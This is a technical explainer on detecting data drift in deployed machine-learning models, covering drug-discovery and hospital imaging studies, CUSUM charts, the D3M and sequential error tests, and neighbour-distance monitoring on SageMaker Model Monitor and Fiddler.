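The project tests changed most, probably because chemists worked through different families of molecules while searching for a drug. Their molecules' structures also changed more. Friesacher and colleagues measured this structural change using MMD with Tanimoto similarity as the kernel, and between periods 4 and 5 it averaged about 0.050 for the project tests and 0.011 for the ADMET tests. The data comes from a different company, but such small changes in ADMET molecules are consistent with Merck's finding that unfamiliar chemical space didn't explain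 its models' errors.

Drift also affected the models' uncertainty estimates, which chemists have to rely on until measurements arrive. The researchers compared an ordinary neural network with more elaborate methods, including a deep ensemble and a Bayesian network. The deep ensemble averages the predictions of 25 networks trained from different starting points, and the Bayesian network treats each weight as a range of possible values. Both should give less confident predictions for unfamiliar molecules.

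On seven of the eight ADMET tests, the ensemble or the Bayesian network gave the most reliable probabilities. Drift was greater in the seven project tests, and there the ordinary network matched the ensemble on four or five, depending on the measure. Friesacher and colleagues suspect that the changing share of successful molecules caused this.

Recalibrating the ensemble's probabilities on the period just before the test improved them in eight of the 15 cases. It tended to help less when the molecules in the two periods differed more.

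Recalibrating the random forests helped on one project test and hurt on another. On project test 7, it cut the cross-entropy, a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes, from 0.53 to 0.32. The share of active molecules had fallen from about half in the training data to 19% in the calibration period, and it fell further to 8% in the test period, so the adjustment was in the right direction. On project test 1, recalibration raised the cross-entropy from 0.68 to 0.81. The share of active molecules had dropped to 24% in the calibration period but rose to 36% in the test period, so the adjustment probably went too far.

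The best method in one period was often not the best in another, and the researchers recommend re-evaluating the models whenever new data arrives.

Similarity to the training molecules can reveal some errors that disagreement among an ensemble's predictions misses. *Molecular Similarity-Based Domain Applicability Metric Efficiently Identifies Out-of-Domain Compounds* (2018) showed this for large errors in melting-point predictions, which ensemble disagreement failed to identify even though the training sets were large.

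## Hospital models and the difference between harmful and harmless shift

Merck could check its models because its laboratories eventually measured many of the molecules. Hospitals also have to wait for the correct answer, a confirmed diagnosis that may arrive weeks or months after the prediction, and patients may come to harm in the meantime. Paying doctors to label images sooner is expensive. Replacing a scanner, changing how staff take images or starting to treat a different mix of patients can affect a model.

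Checking a small labelled sample each month can also mislead. In an invented example, a hospital labels 90 men and 10 women each month to match its former patient mix. The model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, so the sample shows an error rate of about 9.2%. If the real mix becomes 10% men and 90% women, the model is wrong for 18.8% of patients, but the sample still shows about 9.2%. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) use a similar example in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* to argue that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as accuracy.

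Many changes in the inputs do no damage, however. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift harmful if it raises the model's expected error by more than a tolerance that the user chooses:

$$R_{\text{live}}>R_{\text{source}}+\varepsilon.$$

Here $R_{\text{source}}$ is the error on data like the training data, $R_{\text{live}}$ is the error on live data and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. If a model's error is normally 10% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, a shift that raises the error to 13% counts as harmless. The definition uses average error, so a shift can count as harmless even when predictions get much worse for a small group of patients.

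### Chest X-rays during the arrival of COVID-19

Kore and colleagues tested drift detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays that a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, took between 2016 and 2020. A classifier looked for 14 findings in each image. Because of the pandemic, a previously uncommon pattern of cloudy patches in both lungs rapidly became more common from March 2020, and fewer people came in with other illnesses.

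The researchers compared three detectors, none of which needs labels. One used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them, to turn each X-ray into 512 numbers. Another used only the classifier's 14 outputs, and the third combined the two. All three used the MMD test from the DataEval section to compare two sets of images.

To study the pandemic, the researchers repeatedly compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the periods. The combined detector picked up the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The classifier's average AUROC hardly changed.

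They also created artificial drift by replacing part of a sample of 4,000 images with images from one group of patients. The combined detector was usually the most sensitive, and the classifier's outputs alone did nearly as well. Sensitivity varied greatly between groups. Replacing 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. This may be partly because only 6% of patients were in the younger group, so a 5% replacement almost doubled their share. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because an increase in inpatients, the largest group, was easier to detect than an increase in outpatients.

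Sample size strongly affected whether a shift could be detected. When the researchers increased the share of men, the p-value never fell below 0.1 with 500 images. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once they had replaced 40% of the sample. A large radiology provider might take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one could need months. The pandemic was detectable with 500 images, presumably because it changed the images much more than the added men did.

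Kore and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to drift. AUROC is especially insensitive because it depends only on ranking, so it may not change when a finding becomes more or less common. Averaging over 14 findings can also hide a drop in the score for one of them. When the researchers changed the mix of hospital sites, the average scores changed by less than 3%. Scores for individual findings changed more, but they were also noisy.

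The flat AUROC could also mean that the pandemic was mostly a harmless shift for this classifier. The study can't settle this because its labels came from software that processed the radiologists' reports and had no category for COVID-19. The AUROC therefore shows that the classifier still ranked the 14 familiar findings well, but it doesn't show whether the classifier handled the new disease safely.

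None of these detectors retrieves neighbours, but the autoencoder test compares embeddings, so a neighbour-distance test would probably face the same shortage of images. It might also have reacted less to the pandemic, because a fall in other illnesses changes the mix of images without making any of them unfamiliar, and the training set might already have contained some lungs with similar cloudy patches. Even if distances had risen, that alone would not have shown that the classifier was making more mistakes.

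### Adding up small rises with a CUSUM chart

A hospital that sees few patients a day can combine evidence from many days instead of waiting for one large batch. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart does this by adding up small deviations from normal. Hospitals used these charts before they had AI to monitor. For example, *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* (Sibanda and Sibanda, 2007) used one to track how many newborns were in poor condition five minutes after birth.

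To detect a rise, the chart updates a running total each day:

$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-\mu_0-k).$$

Here $x_i$ is the day's average neighbour distance, $\mu_0$ is its normal value and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total $S_i$ starts at zero and can't go below it, so a run of days with low distances can't hide a later rise. The chart raises an alarm when $S_i$ exceeds a threshold $h$. If $\sigma$ is the normal standard deviation of the daily average, common choices are $k=\sigma/2$ and $h=4\sigma$.

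Suppose the daily average is normally 10.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so $k=0.1$ and $h=0.8$ (the numbers are invented).

| Day | Average neighbour distance | Change before the zero limit | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 9.9 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 10.3 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 10.2 | +0.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 10.4 | +0.3 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 10.2 | +0.1 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 10.3 | +0.2 | 0.9 (alarm) |

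No single day is more than two standard deviations above normal, so a chart that flags only days beyond three standard deviations would not have raised an alarm. If daily averages are independent and normally distributed, a CUSUM chart with these settings takes about eight days on average to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation, compared with about 44 for the three-sigma chart. The CUSUM chart also raises more false alarms, about one every 336 days instead of one every 741. Weekly patterns or other links between days would change these figures.

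Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, used CUSUM charts to track how similar medical images were to the training images. Most of the researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. They measured the cosine similarity between each image's embedding and the average embedding of the training images, rather than those of its nearest neighbours, then averaged the results for each day. Similarity falls when images become unfamiliar, so the relevant CUSUM total tracks falls rather than rises.

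In one simulation of a clinic that receives 100 images a day for 60 days, up to 1% of the images in the first month were not chest X-rays, and this rose to between 2% and 4% in the second. The CUSUM chart raised an alarm on day 31, the first day of the change. The three-sigma chart of daily averages was less effective, because a few strange images barely change an average taken over 100 images.

In another simulation, the new images were chest X-rays of children, which made up 3% to 5% of the daily total. CUSUM detected the change within a day, but it had raised false alarms before the change. The results of checking each image separately would have been harder to act on, because that check caught 85% of the children's X-rays but wrongly flagged 15% of the adults'. On a day with four children and 96 adults, it would flag about three children and 14 adults.

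An alarm also doesn't show what caused it. Zamzmi and colleagues point out that the children's images might have stood out because of the children's age, the hospital the images came from or how staff took them. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) recommend in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* that hospitals investigate the cause of an alarm with the model's developer before deciding whether to correct anything.

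A neighbour distance could replace the distance from the average image without any change to the chart, and it should help when ordinary images form several separate clusters.

### Monitoring commercial X-ray tools at two NHS trusts

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a broader system with two commercial tools for reading chest X-rays. FAMOS processes images inside each hospital and shares only summary results. The researchers ran it on 898 past X-rays from one British National Health Service trust and 564 from another.

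FAMOS checks inputs with embeddings from a general X-ray model. It reduces the embeddings to their main directions of variation and flags images with a large Hotelling's $T^2$, which is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average image. It flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays at the first trust, and about 90% of these had real quality problems, most often poor positioning. However, the researchers based the threshold on the 90th percentile of the same images' scores, so FAMOS was bound to flag nearly a tenth of them, whatever their quality. A hospital that wants to know whether image quality is getting worse needs a threshold based on images from an earlier period.

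The system also runs CUSUM charts on the tools' outputs. For each finding, it uses the patient's age and sex to estimate how likely a positive result is, then tests whether the odds have doubled or halved. If the expected chance is 10%, a positive result adds 0.60 to the chart for doubled odds and a negative result subtracts 0.10. The charts signalled a change in three findings for one tool and one for the other. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the researchers didn't adjust for running many charts, so some of these signals may be due to chance. A real increase in disease would also trigger the chart.

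The third check was how often staff accepted the tools' output. At one trust, the estimated acceptance rate rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, while at the other it stayed about the same. Without correct diagnoses to compare against, nobody could tell whether the staff had learned when to trust the tools or had become less careful. The system also deleted the second trust's input and output data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted it.

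### D3M: an alarm based on disagreement

The monitors above look for change of any kind, but Nguyen and colleagues designed D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) to ignore harmless changes. It relies on disagreement between models that fit the same training data well but can give different answers on other inputs. If these models agree about a patient seen after deployment, the training data probably determines the answer. If they disagree more than usual, the deployed model's answer is less trustworthy.

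Training many complete models would take a lot of computation, so D3M makes only the last layer of the network uncertain. For each input, this layer gives a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. The deployed model predicts the class with the highest average probability, and random draws from these ranges are used in place of the alternative models.

Before deployment, D3M draws a random batch of $m$ inputs from held-out data and generates 5,000 alternative sets of predictions. For each set, it calculates the share of inputs on which the alternative answer $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ differs from the deployed model's answer $\bar y_i$. It keeps the largest share:

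$$\phi=\max_k\;\frac{\#\{i:\hat y_i^{(k)}\neq\bar y_i\}}{m}.$$

Repeating this for 1,000 batches shows how much disagreement is normal. After deployment, D3M calculates $\phi$ for each live batch in the same way and raises an alarm if $\phi$ is above, say, the 95th percentile of the normal values. Suppose that threshold is 30% and a batch contains 20 patients. If one alternative set differs from the deployed model on eight of them, $\phi$ is at least 40% and D3M raises an alarm.

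The hospital needs to keep only the network and the 1,000 normal values, which avoids the privacy problem of storing patients' training records alongside the monitor.

This version can miss a whole batch of patients if the network is confidently wrong about them. D3M draws each patient's alternative answers separately, so $\phi$ depends on how unsure the network is about each patient. When the network is confident about the whole batch, nearly all the alternatives will agree with it. Neighbour distance could still detect such a batch if its inputs are unfamiliar.

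### What the guarantee covers

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealised version of D3M that searches a chosen family for all models that are accurate on the training data. They assume two classes and a fixed rule linking inputs to correct answers, which excludes concept drift. If no accurate alternative disagrees with the deployed model more on live data than on training data, the false-alarm rate is at most slightly above the chosen level, and the excess shrinks rapidly as the training set grows. If the maximum disagreement has risen, D3M detects the rise with high probability, given enough live inputs.

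The detection guarantee fails when the deployed model is poorly trained. The alternative models may then disagree with it so much on ordinary data that a harmful shift doesn't raise the maximum disagreement. D3M would detect that shift barely more often than it raises false alarms, no matter how large the batch is.

More disagreement also doesn't imply lower accuracy, because the alternatives may disagree with the deployed model on inputs where it is right. The reverse does hold if the model family contains the correct rule. A fall in accuracy then implies that some accurate alternative disagrees more, because the correct rule is itself such an alternative. The paper gives a condition under which more disagreement would imply lower accuracy, but no shift can meet it. Disagreement would have to rise by more than twice the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability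 of any set of inputs. The inputs on which two models disagree are one such set, so their probability can't rise by more than that distance. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms about disagreement, but not about accuracy.

### Results on benchmarks and hospital records

The researchers tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart-disease records from new hospitals, a new set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, and images of lymph-node tissue from a new hospital. The table shows how often each method detected the shift from 50 live inputs, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

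| Method | Heart disease | New photographs | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Disagreement within an ensemble (uncertainty) | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Domain classifier | 98% | 4% | 59% |

The new photographs are the most informative case. They look so much like the old ones that the distance method, MMD and the domain classifier detected almost no shift, even though models do slightly worse on the new ones. The methods based on uncertainty or disagreement detected the shift most of the time.

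Detectron did better than D3M on two of the three shifts, but it needs the training data and has to retrain a model for each check. D3M's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points on heart disease. With 200 live inputs, D3M detected each of the three shifts at least 99% of the time.

D3M would probably perform worse at a new hospital than in these figures. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly by how well they detected the harmful shifts, which a hospital couldn't do before a shift had happened. They also counted only training runs whose false-alarm rate on ordinary data was below 10%. A hospital could apply this second filter by testing the monitor on held-out patients and retraining it if it raised too many alarms.

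The most realistic test used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days, using about 900 features such as laboratory results from the first 48 hours. The researchers trained it on records from before 2018 and tested it on later six-month periods up to 2021. The model's performance barely fell, and D3M raised fewer unnecessary alarms than the comparison methods.

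They then created a harmful shift by training a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and testing it on batches with a growing share of patients over 85. Performance fell clearly, and all the methods detected the larger shifts. On these records, D3M therefore raised fewer alarms when little was wrong but did not find more real problems.

### How D3M and a distance monitor would respond

The comparison didn't include a neighbour-distance test, so the table below gives the responses to expect from how each method works, not measured results.

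| Change | Neighbour-distance monitor | D3M |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless shift:** a new scanner alters the images, but the model's answers are still right | Raises an alarm if the embeddings have moved away from the training data | Stays quiet if the network is as sure as before |
| **Harmful shift to unfamiliar inputs:** the hospital starts admitting a kind of patient absent from the training data | Raises an alarm if the embedding captures the difference | Raises an alarm if the network becomes less sure, but misses confident errors |
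| **Harmful shift among familiar inputs:** more patients are borderline cases | Usually misses it, because similar patients are in the training data | Can raise an alarm, because the alternatives disagree about borderline cases |
| **Pure concept drift:** a new treatment saves patients who would previously have died, but their early records look the same | Misses it | Misses it |

If the distance to the nearest training examples rises but D3M raises no alarm, the shift may be harmless, or the model may be making confident errors on a new kind of case. A hospital should label some of the most distant cases to help tell which before dismissing the rise in distance.

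### Testing for harm as labels arrive

A hospital can detect concept drift once correct labels arrive, even if they are late or cover only some patients. It could test the error rate after every new batch, but each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this problem with a sequential test, which allows continuous checking from the start.

The test calculates an upper bound $U$ on the model's normal error from held-out data. As live labels arrive, it keeps updating a lower bound $L_t$ on the live error, and it raises an alarm when

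$$L_t>U+\varepsilon.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the upper bound is 12% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, so the test raises an alarm only when the lower bound exceeds 17%. After 100 labels, the model has been wrong 25% of the time, but the lower bound is only 10%, so there is no alarm. After 1,000 labels with the same error rate, the lower bound is 20%, so the test raises an alarm.

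The lower bound is designed to hold at all times, not just at one planned check. If the shift stays harmless, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most the level the hospital chose, such as 5%. The guarantee doesn't assume any particular kind of shift, and a version of the test works even when the live data keeps changing.

The test can be slow to detect a problem that begins late, because it averages over all live cases so far. If the error is 10% for the first 9,000 patients and then jumps to 30%, the average takes almost 5,000 more patients to reach 17%. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at each point in time and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The original limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm then no longer applies, so a hospital has to consider the average time between false alarms instead.

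Labels must also come from a fair sample of patients. If doctors order a confirming scan mainly when the model predicts a problem, the test will include few of the cases the model missed.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should test separately for a change in the data and for a fall in performance, with known error rates for both. Under their proposal, a hospital that finds a significant change in the data then tests whether performance has fallen by more than a clinically meaningful amount. If it has, the hospital identifies the affected patients and collects labels from them to correct the model. They acknowledge that the performance test needs labels and that reducing this need is an open problem.

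Their order of testing works for concept drift only if the first test includes labels as well as inputs. A hospital that waited for an input alarm before checking performance would never investigate the new treatment in the table above. Hospitals should therefore also label a small random sample on a regular schedule.

### Guidance from regulators and professional bodies

Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found plans for this kind of monitoring for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA, even though the agency's guidelines for medical software emphasise monitoring real-world performance. In a joint statement, five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand also recommend monitoring AI tools for drifts in accuracy after their introduction (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools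 in Radiology*).

American policy was still developing in late 2026. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper imposes no requirements, but the agency asked for comments on topics including how to monitor these devices after approval. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI was among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027. American and British regulators discussed more suitable rules for generative AI at an industry conference in October, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

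The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices but has had no central way to track how they perform in use, according to Yesil's *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (2026). In December 2026, Yesil reported that the agency had awarded ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, a contract to develop a surveillance system.

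## Running neighbour checks on production monitoring platforms

A hospital or company that wants to run these checks every day needs software to record each input, compare it with a baseline and alert someone. Many teams use a commercial platform for this, such as Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor or Fiddler. Neither retrieves an input's nearest training examples as standard, but a team can calculate neighbour distances itself and use the platform to chart them and send alerts.

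### How Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor works

Model Monitor checks models that run on SageMaker, the machine-learning service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). The team first turns on data capture, which saves the model's inputs and outputs. Model Monitor summarises the training data as a baseline and suggests limits for each feature, such as a normal range. On a schedule, often hourly, it compares newly captured data with the baseline and lists any violations in a report. It also sends the results to CloudWatch, AWS's general monitoring service, where the team can set alarms.

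Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, found that capturing data changed processor and memory use by less than 1%. They also describe drift tests that avoid alarms about trivial differences in large batches by checking whether two distributions differ by more than a tolerance set by the user. With a tolerance of two years, for example, a rise in customers' average age from 40.0 to 40.3 wouldn't cause an alarm, however many customers there were.

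Model Monitor's built-in statistics cover only tabular data. For an image classifier, it can analyse the output labels but not the input images, according to AWS's *Data and model quality monitoring with Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*. Data capture does not record the network's intermediate results, so it saves embeddings only if the model returns them with its predictions. Capture also stops when the disk is nearly full, which can leave gaps in the record.

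A team can avoid the first limit by writing its own monitor, but Nigenda and colleagues report that only one in three customers did so.

AWS closed Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features. Classmethod (2026) lists the same closing date for SageMaker Clarify, which Model Monitor uses to track bias and feature importance.

AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends replacing Model Monitor with open-source templates, CloudWatch and QuickSight, a dashboard tool. The templates for drift use Evidently AI's software to test each feature separately. By default, one template raises an alert when more than 30% of features have drifted and another when more than 5% have. For a model with 20 features, the first therefore needs seven drifted features to raise an alert and the second needs two. For embeddings,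 Evidently AI recommends a domain classifier as the default test, not a neighbour search.

### A text monitor that averages over the whole training sample

AWS's *Detect NLP data drift using custom Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* shows how to build a custom monitor for text. The monitor converts each live sentence into 768 numbers and computes its cosine similarity to every sentence in a sample of the training data. If the average similarity is below 0.5, the monitor adds the sentence to a report.

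This looks like a neighbour check but works very differently. If $u$ is the live embedding divided by its length, and $u_1,\dots,u_N$ are the training embeddings treated in the same way, the average similarity is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u\cdot u_i=u\cdot\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i\right).$$

The right-hand side compares the input with a single average of all the training sentences. Suppose the training data covers ten equally common topics, and sentences have a similarity of 1 within a topic and 0 between topics. A live sentence identical to a training sentence would then have an average similarity of only 0.1, and the monitor would report it.

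AWS's sample report lists ordinary sentences such as "Thanks so much for driving me home", which scored 0.37. These may have been unlike the training data, which came from linguistics publications, but the average can't show whether they were. To turn the script into a neighbour check, a team would keep only the $k$ highest similarities for each sentence and choose the threshold with a calibration set.

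### Fiddler's cluster counts

Fiddler groups the baseline data into clusters and checks whether live data falls into them in the same proportions. A team can supply its own embeddings or have Fiddler create them. As Fiddler AI's *Detecting Drift in Multi-Dimensional ML and GenAI Model Data* explains, the platform uses k-means, a method that finds a chosen number of cluster centres and assigns each example to the nearest one. Suppose a spam filter's baseline has three clusters (the numbers are invented):

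| Cluster | Share of baseline emails | Share of live emails |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletters | 50% | 40% |
| Personal messages | 30% | 25% |
| Delivery notices | 20% | 35% |

A common way to measure the difference between two such columns is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\frac12\sum_j p_j\log_2\frac{p_j}{m_j}+\frac12\sum_j q_j\log_2\frac{q_j}{m_j},\qquad m_j=\frac{p_j+q_j}{2}.$$

Here $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the baseline and live shares of cluster $j$. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets of data have no clusters in common. For these emails it is about 0.02. The team needs to measure how much it varies between ordinary batches before choosing a threshold.

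Counting live inputs by their nearest cluster resembles neighbour retrieval but is coarser and needs less computation. It compares each input with a few cluster centres instead of the training examples, so five clusters require five distance calculations per input rather than perhaps a million. It can also detect a change that neighbour distances miss. In the earlier example of two equal clusters, A and B, where all the live data fell in A, the divergence would be 0.31.

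But an input counts towards its nearest cluster, however far away that cluster is, so the parcel email with the QR code would probably count as one more delivery notice. Fiddler's drift score also uses distances to the cluster centres, which may reveal some unfamiliar inputs. Even so, an input can be far from a centre but beside a training example, or close to a centre that has no training examples near it.

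Fiddler suggests starting with three to eight clusters. With so few, a new kind of message that makes up 1% of the mail would probably be grouped into a large cluster and go unnoticed. More clusters might separate it, but each would contain fewer live emails, so each cluster's share of the mail would vary more by chance. Fiddler also warns that clusters can be hard to interpret and may miss subtle concept drift. Clusters, like neighbour distances, cannot detect pure concept drift at all.

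Fiddler AI also offers a three-dimensional plot of baseline and live embeddings, where users can select points and read their details. Baseline points that appear next to a live point may not be its true neighbours, because reducing hundreds of dimensions to three distorts distances. The plot's "number of neighbors" setting changes only the layout.

Fiddler's future as a drift monitor is uncertain. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike announced plans to buy it in November 2026. *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) describes Fiddler's product as a tool for testing and protecting AI agents. The deal was still pending on 17 November. If it closes, CrowdStrike plans to sell the software as Falcon Observe, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Announces Fiddler AI Collaboration to Monitor Agent Activity* (2026). Google's neighbour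 service is also closing, so a team should keep its logs and index in a portable format.

### Logging embeddings and searching the index

To add neighbour checks to a platform, a team starts by logging each input's embedding along with its prediction, the time and the model version. One million embeddings of 768 numbers, at four bytes per number, take up

$$1{,}000{,}000\times768\times4\text{ bytes}\approx3.1\text{ GB}.$$

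An index of a million training examples takes up about 3 GB, so it fits in an ordinary computer's memory. Logging the embeddings of a million live inputs a day adds about 3 GB daily, or 1.1 TB a year. The team can save space by deleting the embeddings after a few weeks and keeping only the search results. Ten neighbour identifiers of eight bytes each and ten distances of four bytes each take up 120 bytes per input, or 44 GB a year.

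The search can run in hourly batches after the model has returned its predictions. If the team wants to withhold suspicious predictions, the search must run before they are returned. An exact search compares each input with every training example, which takes 768 million multiplications for this index. A million inputs a day is about 12 a second, which one server can handle. With 100 million training examples, the embeddings would take up 307 GB and each search would need 100 times as much computation.

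Approximate search is faster because it looks at only part of the index. Google's service, for example, searches only the most promising groups. Another common method links each training example to similar ones and follows the links towards the live input. Recall is the share of the true nearest neighbours that the search finds.

Suppose an input's four nearest training examples are at distances of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and $k=3$. If the search misses the one at 0.9, it returns those at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1, so the distance to the third neighbour is 1.1 instead of 1.0. As long as the search calculates exact distances for the examples it finds, missing a neighbour can only increase the neighbour distance.

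Approximate search can cause false alarms, but it won't miss an unfamiliar input. The team can therefore run the approximate search on every input, then run an exact search only on the inputs it flags. If the threshold comes from exact distances, the final flags are the same as if the team had run an exact search on every input.

Recall may be lower for unusual inputs, because their nearest neighbours can be scattered over many groups. The team should therefore measure recall on flagged inputs as well as ordinary ones.

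Storing each number in one byte instead of four would shrink the index to about 0.8 GB. The distances would then be slightly too large or too small, so the monitor could miss an unfamiliar input close to the threshold. Keeping a random 1% of the training examples would need only 31 MB, and Sun and colleagues found that this hardly affected detection on ImageNet. But a reviewer would usually not see the closest training examples, because the index would be missing 99% of the training set.

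### Charting distances by window and subgroup

Once the team has stored the distances, both platforms can compare them with a baseline, as they would any other numeric column. The baseline should come from a calibration set, not from the training examples.

Nigenda and colleagues describe a way to combine results from different hours and machines without keeping every value. To track an average, Model Monitor stores a count and a sum for each hour. Suppose 1,000 inputs in one hour have distances totalling 1,000, and 3,000 inputs in the next have distances totalling 3,600. The average over both hours is 4,600/4,000 = 1.15. Averaging the two hourly averages would give 1.10, which is wrong because the second hour had more inputs. Medians and other percentiles need a more complex summary and are usually approximate.

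The team should also chart important subgroups separately. If one clinic sends 2% of a hospital's images and its average distance rises by one standard deviation, the hospital's overall average rises by only 0.02 standard deviations. Each subgroup needs its own baseline, because a rare group may always be farther from the training data.

Alarms are less reliable for small subgroups. Nigenda and colleagues tested this with a bias alarm on a standard income dataset. With about 2,000 examples, the alarm was almost always right. With about 200, it was right more than 80% of the time when the bias was large or absent, and slightly less often when it was moderate. Monitoring many subgroups also requires more tests, which raises the number of false alarms. Fifty daily tests at a 5% false-alarm rate produce two or three false alarms a day.

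### Fifty thousand flags a day

Suppose a system receives a million inputs a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are novel. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate that catches 71% of novel inputs, as in one of Sun and colleagues' tests, would flag 710 novel inputs and 49,950 ordinary ones. Only 1.4% of the roughly 50,700 flagged inputs would be novel. If each took 30 seconds to check, the team would need more than 50 people working eight hours a day.

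Reviewers can reduce this load by ranking the flags by distance and checking only the most extreme ones. The table shows the effect of stricter thresholds, assuming the distances of ordinary and novel inputs are both normally distributed with the same spread.

| False-alarm rate | Flagged per day | Novel inputs caught | Share of flags that are novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,660 | 710 | 1.4% |
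| 1% | 10,439 | 449 | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 1,185 | 186 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 164 | 64 | 39% |

At the 0.1% setting, the checks would take about ten hours, and the team would still see 186 novel inputs a day. It would miss the other 814, but this may not matter if they belong to the same few new kinds. Real distances may not follow these curves, and the most extreme inputs are often corrupted files. Grouping similar flags and showing one from each group stops hundreds of copies of the same fault from filling the queue.

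Checking a random sample of flagged inputs shows roughly how many are novel. In a sample of 300, about four would be novel. Random sampling is much less useful for finding novel inputs that the detector missed, because only about one in 3,300 unflagged inputs is novel.

The team can also use the daily number of flags as a batch alarm, reviewing flagged inputs only when that number changes. If the share of novel inputs doubled to 0.2%, the detector would flag about 660 more inputs a day. If inputs are independent, the daily total has a standard deviation of only about 220, so this rise would be three standard deviations. Real traffic usually varies more, so the team should measure the variation over several normal weeks. A CUSUM chart could detect a smaller, sustained rise.

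### Choosing what to do after an alert

After an alert, a person should look at a few flagged inputs beside their nearest training examples, with the correct labels and the model's predictions for those examples. Voxel51's *Embedding drift* also recommends inspecting the samples before deciding whether to retrain, recalibrate or collect more data.

| What the inspection shows | What to do |
|---|---|
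| The inputs share a technical fault, such as blank images, missing values or the wrong units | Fix the data feed and rerun the affected predictions |
| The inputs are valid, but nobody knows whether the predictions are right | Label a sample |
| Labels show that the model is often wrong about a kind of input that will keep arriving | Collect more labelled examples and retrain |
| Labels show that the predictions are still good enough | Leave the model alone and keep labelling a small sample |

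The data feed is worth checking first, because retraining on faulty data can build the fault into the model. Nigenda and colleagues give the example of an alert that live data has the wrong number of columns. If another system has changed how it encodes a feature, undoing that change may be the quickest fix.

If the team leaves the model unchanged, it can add the labelled inputs to the reference set so that similar ones stop causing alarms. It should mark them as later additions, because the model hasn't trained on them. Otherwise, a reviewer might wrongly conclude that the original training data covered such inputs.

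Retraining only when necessary can save money. In a simulation of drift, Nigenda and colleagues compared retraining at fixed intervals with retraining when the model's error rose. Retraining when error rose gave lower error for the same number of retrainings, but measuring error requires labels. A policy based only on neighbour distance would trigger retraining after harmless shifts and miss concept drift.

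### Rebuilding the index after retraining

After retraining, the team has to recompute every embedding, because embeddings from the old and new models are not comparable. Suppose the old model gives two inputs the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The new model learns the same features in the opposite order, so it gives them (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The two inputs are 0.89 apart in both versions, but the first input's old and new embeddings are 1.41 apart. Searching the old index with new embeddings would therefore make a familiar input look unfamiliar.

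The thresholds also need recalculating, since a distance of 1.0 may be ordinary for one model and extreme for the next. The team can prepare the new index and thresholds in advance and deploy them with the new model. Each distance should be stored with its model version. For charts that span several versions, p-values are better than raw distances because computing them from each version's own calibration set puts them on the same scale.

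The calibration examples must stay out of the training data for every version of the model. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Inference meta-monitoring for Amazon SageMaker AI endpoints with Amazon Quick* describes a fixed rule that uses each transaction's identifier to assign it to either the training data or the 20% set aside for evaluation. The rule always assigns a transaction to the same set, so the evaluation transactions stay out of training whenever the team retrains.

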